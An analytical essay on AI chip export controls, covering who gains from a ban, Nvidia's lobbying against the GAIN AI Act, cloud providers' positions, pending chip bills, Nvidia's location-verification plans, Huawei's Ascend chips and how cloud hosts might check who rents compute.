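Governments that want to control computing power need help from the companies that sell and rent out chips, because Nvidia knows who buys its hardware and Amazon can see who rents its servers. Both companies profit from open models, but an export ban takes customers away from Nvidia and leaves Amazon with fewer competitors for scarce chips.

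### Who gains from an export ban

Suppose a single company sells chips to American and Chinese buyers at the same price, p, and has no costs. The Americans buy 100 − p chips and the Chinese buy 80 − p. The table compares a shortage, when factories can make only 40 chips, with a case where they can make as many as the company wants.

| Situation | Price | Sold in the US | Sold in China | Seller earns |
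|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, exports allowed | $70 | 30 | 10 | $2,800 |
| Shortage, exports banned | $60 | 40 | 0 | $2,400 |
| No shortage, exports allowed | $45 | 55 | 35 | $4,050 |
| No shortage, exports banned | $50 | 50 | 0 | $2,500 |

During the shortage, the ban costs the seller 14% of its income, and American buyers get more chips at a lower price. Without a shortage, the ban costs the seller 38% of its income, and Americans pay slightly more because the seller no longer has to keep its price low to attract Chinese buyers. A chip maker should therefore oppose a ban in either case, but less strongly when chips are scarce, and American buyers should want one mainly during a shortage.

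Some buyers, especially Anthropic and OpenAI, also gain when a ban weakens Chinese competitors such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Application companies have mixed interests. Cursor might pay less for computing, but it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and future Kimi models will probably be worse if Moonshot has fewer chips. Clouds that host free Chinese models have the same problem.

### Nvidia's lobbying

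Nvidia attacked the diffusion rule as soon as the Biden administration announced it in January 2025. Fortune (2025) suggested at the time that Donald Trump might like to use export licences as bargaining points in trade talks. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department issued rules for these sales a little over a month later. Newsday saw the approval as a sign of Nvidia's growing power and Huang's close relationship with the president. The deal gave the government a financial interest in exports it was supposed to police.

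Congress was meanwhile considering the GAIN AI Act. It would have required Nvidia to offer its chips to American customers before getting a licence to sell them to "countries of concern", as Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (2025) explains. Such a rule comes close to a ban during a shortage, because American buyers will take every chip on offer, but adds little more than paperwork for the seller when chips are plentiful.

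Nvidia said it never left American customers short to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist. If so, the bill would have cost Nvidia little, yet the company fought hard against it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied Congress to leave the measure out of the annual defence bill, and Congress did so. The bill's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

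Before meeting Republican senators, Huang said he supported export controls but that American companies had to stay competitive. He thought offering Chinese customers weaker chips would drive them away without slowing China's progress, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. One senator said Huang was not the person to ask for "objective advice" on the subject, Brown reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*.

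In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip limits in the next defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). That fits the prediction for chip makers, since AMD also wants Chinese customers. But when Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Banks challenged him over his new claim that he supported the legislation. The shortage can't explain this change because chips were already scarce in September.

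A scandal is a better explanation. Huang had resigned in November after news of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The former executive is suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang says he does not believe. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the scandal had made new chip laws more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The suspicion gives Nvidia good reason to stop opposing such laws in public.

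Huang also told the committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain in which other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers, and said Nvidia had complied with the rules. In spring 2025, when Anthropic wrote about smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, Nvidia had accused it of telling "tall tales". Nvidia has little financial reason to look for smuggling, since it earns as much from a chip that ends up in China as from one that stays in Singapore.

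### The companies that buy the chips

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act and that officials in Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Anthropic also supported it, while Google and Meta had not taken a position.

Microsoft and Amazon behaved as the example predicts. Both wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. They later signed Nvidia's letter in favour of open weights, so they agreed with Nvidia about free models but not about chips. Google's silence is less surprising than Meta's because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and depends less on Nvidia's.

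Meta had as much reason as Microsoft to want priority access to Nvidia's chips. It may have kept quiet because Chinese companies advertising on Facebook and Instagram brought in about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024. According to Axios's summary, Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay covered who should control models and how quickly companies may release them, but not chip exports. Meta therefore fits neither side of the prediction.

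Amazon's interests may change once it sells Trainium3 chips outside its own cloud, because it too will then lose customers to export limits. If Amazon starts lobbying against the limits, that will be good evidence that it had supported them because it was a buyer.

Anthropic goes further than the cloud companies by opposing all sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei reasons that more powerful models need more compute and China can make only a limited number of chips itself, so it can't build the best models without American chips. He adds that the limits would make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law, which would indirectly reduce the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks.

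His position also suits Anthropic commercially, because the company buys huge amounts of compute and competes with Chinese developers. Its support for controls therefore can't show whether the company acts from principle or self-interest. Limits on Anthropic's own use of compute would be a better test, because complying with them would cost the company money.

### Where the rules stand

On the day Huang testified, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, Faisal reports. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

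| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American customers first call on advanced chips | Left out of the defence bill in December 2025 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limits remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block other licences | Due to be in the new defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Due to be in the new defence bill, not yet law |
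| MATCH Act | Limits sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Due to be in the new defence bill, not yet law |
| H200 rules | Allow sales to China case by case | In force, but Nvidia has stopped selling under them |
| Remote-access rule | Requires licences for chips in data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese-owned companies | In force since November 19, 2026, open for comment until January 19, 2027 |
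| Diffusion rule | Set worldwide limits on chips and closed weights | Mostly removed on November 19, 2026 |

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass, and expects some dealmaking.

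The administration's policy has been inconsistent. The Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies, but documents show the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, according to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*. The remote-access rule also had an unusual origin. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", the bureau that runs export controls.

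### Nvidia and location checks

Nvidia has long opposed letting anyone switch off its chips remotely. In August 2025 it argued that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A location check is less intrusive because it only shows where a chip is.

On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that Nvidia will apply the government's remote-access rules worldwide and set up a national security team. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must similarly join a monitoring programme to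 become official partners.

Nvidia can make such demands because its customers have few alternatives during a shortage. It also stands to gain from them, because Washington has less reason to refuse licences for chips that Nvidia wants to sell in Malaysia and Singapore if those countries look safe. A voluntary system might also lead Congress to write a weaker law.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date for the location verification. If an average chip brings in $40,000, Nvidia sells about 2.7 million per quarter, so the 100,000 in the headline would be a small share of one quarter's sales. The article also cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland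 China, but may not be enough to tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the Malaysian border, because the two can be less than 20 miles apart.

More accurate location data would not solve the problem of remote access, because if a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips are where they are supposed to be. Scott complained about this kind of use in his opening statement, which appears in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). To detect it, somebody has to know who the customers are.

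### Richer chip makers and clouds

Free models shift profit to the companies that provide compute, as the example with two monopolists showed. This could help regulators. Because the developer of an open model can't cut off a dangerous user, the chip makers and cloud providers may be the only large companies left to regulate. They are easy to find, have valuable property and want to keep selling to the government.

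Extra profit would probably make little difference to Nvidia's lobbying budget, because the company could already afford as much lobbying as it wanted. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in that much in less than six minutes.

A rule's cost to the company matters more. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter, about 2% of its revenue, and has told investors to expect nothing from that market. A ban on Blackwell chips therefore takes away little of Nvidia's current revenue. But in August 2025 Huang estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company. As free models such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's become more popular, Chinese companies need more chips to run them, so Nvidia loses more potential sales under a ban.

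A president who thinks the economy depends on a company may protect it without any lobbying. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board about Huang's return. During the Senate hearing, Trump wrote that Huang should be allowed to continue his work if investigators found nothing important.

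However, free models also make money for cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which lobbied against Nvidia's position on exports to China in 2025. The extra money therefore supports both sides of that dispute. Nvidia and the cloud companies are more likely to unite against rules that raise costs for all of them, such as a duty to investigate every customer.

### Easier to change chips

Governments lose some control over computing power if customers can easily switch from regulated chips to others. Anyone who can write the necessary software can adapt an open-weight model to a new chip, whereas users of a closed model must accept the hardware its developer chose. Open-weight models therefore help chips that compete with Nvidia's, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend.

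A company that moves a model from Nvidia's chips to Trainium or TPUs is still subject to American law. Those chips also come from American companies, and TSMC makes them, as it does Nvidia's. More competition among chipmakers might even help the government, because a ban that hurt Nvidia would threaten the whole industry less. Huawei's chips, by contrast, come from China, so American export licences and location checks don't cover them.

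In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. It also published the code it uses to run models on Ascend, so other hosts can use that code instead of repeating DeepSeek's engineering work. DeepSeek gains if more companies can supply it with chips, so the release fits Spolsky's principle, with hardware as the complement. DeepSeek did not say what share of the traffic Ascend handles, though, and serving a finished model is easier than training a new one.

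The main limit on Huawei is how many chips it can make. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

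Seven percent of Colossus 2's computing power is a lot for running free models, and even for training some. If Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 500,000 H200 chips, a cautious figure for a site that uses almost a gigawatt, Horinger would have the equivalent of 35,000. In the earlier estimate, 3,200 such chips could train a model like Ergo in 90 days, so at the same efficiency Horinger could train one in a little over a week. Controls can therefore keep Chinese developers from matching the largest American training runs, but probably not from producing good open models.

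Huang's argument that limits push Chinese buyers away looks weaker if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, because more chips from Nvidia would then add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's. The argument will become stronger if Huawei learns to make many more. It would then have spare chips to sell and a growing collection of models and software that run on them, and cloud companies in other countries could buy its Ascend chips to avoid American conditions.

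The MATCH Act tries to prevent this by limiting the machines China can buy. The costs fall mainly on equipment makers such as ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. Nvidia has less reason to oppose the MATCH Act than the other two bills, because fewer machines in China mean fewer Ascend chips competing with its own.

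### Checking who rents the machines

A cloud company can see much more when it runs an open model for its customers than when it rents them a server. If customers use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon could screen their requests for signs of an attack, much as Anthropic does with Claude. If they run Ergo on a rented server, Amazon mainly sees who pays, how hard the chips are working and how much data goes in and out. That may be enough to recognise a large training run, but a hacker's use of the model can look the same as a hospital's.

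The remote-access rule requires operators to learn who owns their customers. According to Morrison Foerster, a company in Singapore counts as Chinese under it if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such companies long after buying its chips, so one check at the time of purchase is not enough.

All these customers count together towards the limit, which is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 760 would bring in about $20 million a year. An operator can afford to investigate customers who spend millions, but it also has to add up the chips that small customers rent, and a determined buyer could hide behind front companies.

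Criminals who need only one server are much harder to catch. The hacking attack in the earlier estimate would take about nine hours, and renting a server for that long costs about $220 at $3 per chip per hour. If a thorough background check costs $500, the cloud company loses money on every customer who rents that little, honest or not. It could afford an automated identity check for a few dollars, but a criminal might pass one with stolen documents.

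Competition makes hosts less willing to check customers who use open models, because a customer who dislikes one cloud's checks on Kimi can take the same weights to another. Anthropic can set terms for every company that resells Claude, so customers can't avoid its checks by switching to a laxer seller. Open models therefore make the host's checks more important while giving hosts less reason to carry them out.

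Screening requests may also drive away businesses that chose open weights for privacy, since the cloud provider would read what they send to the model. A provider could let customers choose between having their requests screened and passing a stricter check of their identity and purpose. A bank would probably accept the stricter check, while a student experimenting with a model might prefer the screening.

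If the law required the same checks of every cloud provider, none would lose customers to a less careful competitor. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that train large models, but it left office without completing the rule. The rule would not have covered criminals in the United States or foreign competitors of American providers.

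Large clouds might benefit from a wider requirement. They already have lawyers and security staff, so complying would cost Amazon less per customer than it would cost a small host. The remote-access rule also favours American companies, because a local competitor in Malaysia or Singapore needs a licence for chips that qualifying American buyers can get without one.

The strongest incentive may be access to new chips. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". A cloud provider that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers to one that can, so this threat could make it worthwhile to check customers even when the checks cost more than those customers bring in.
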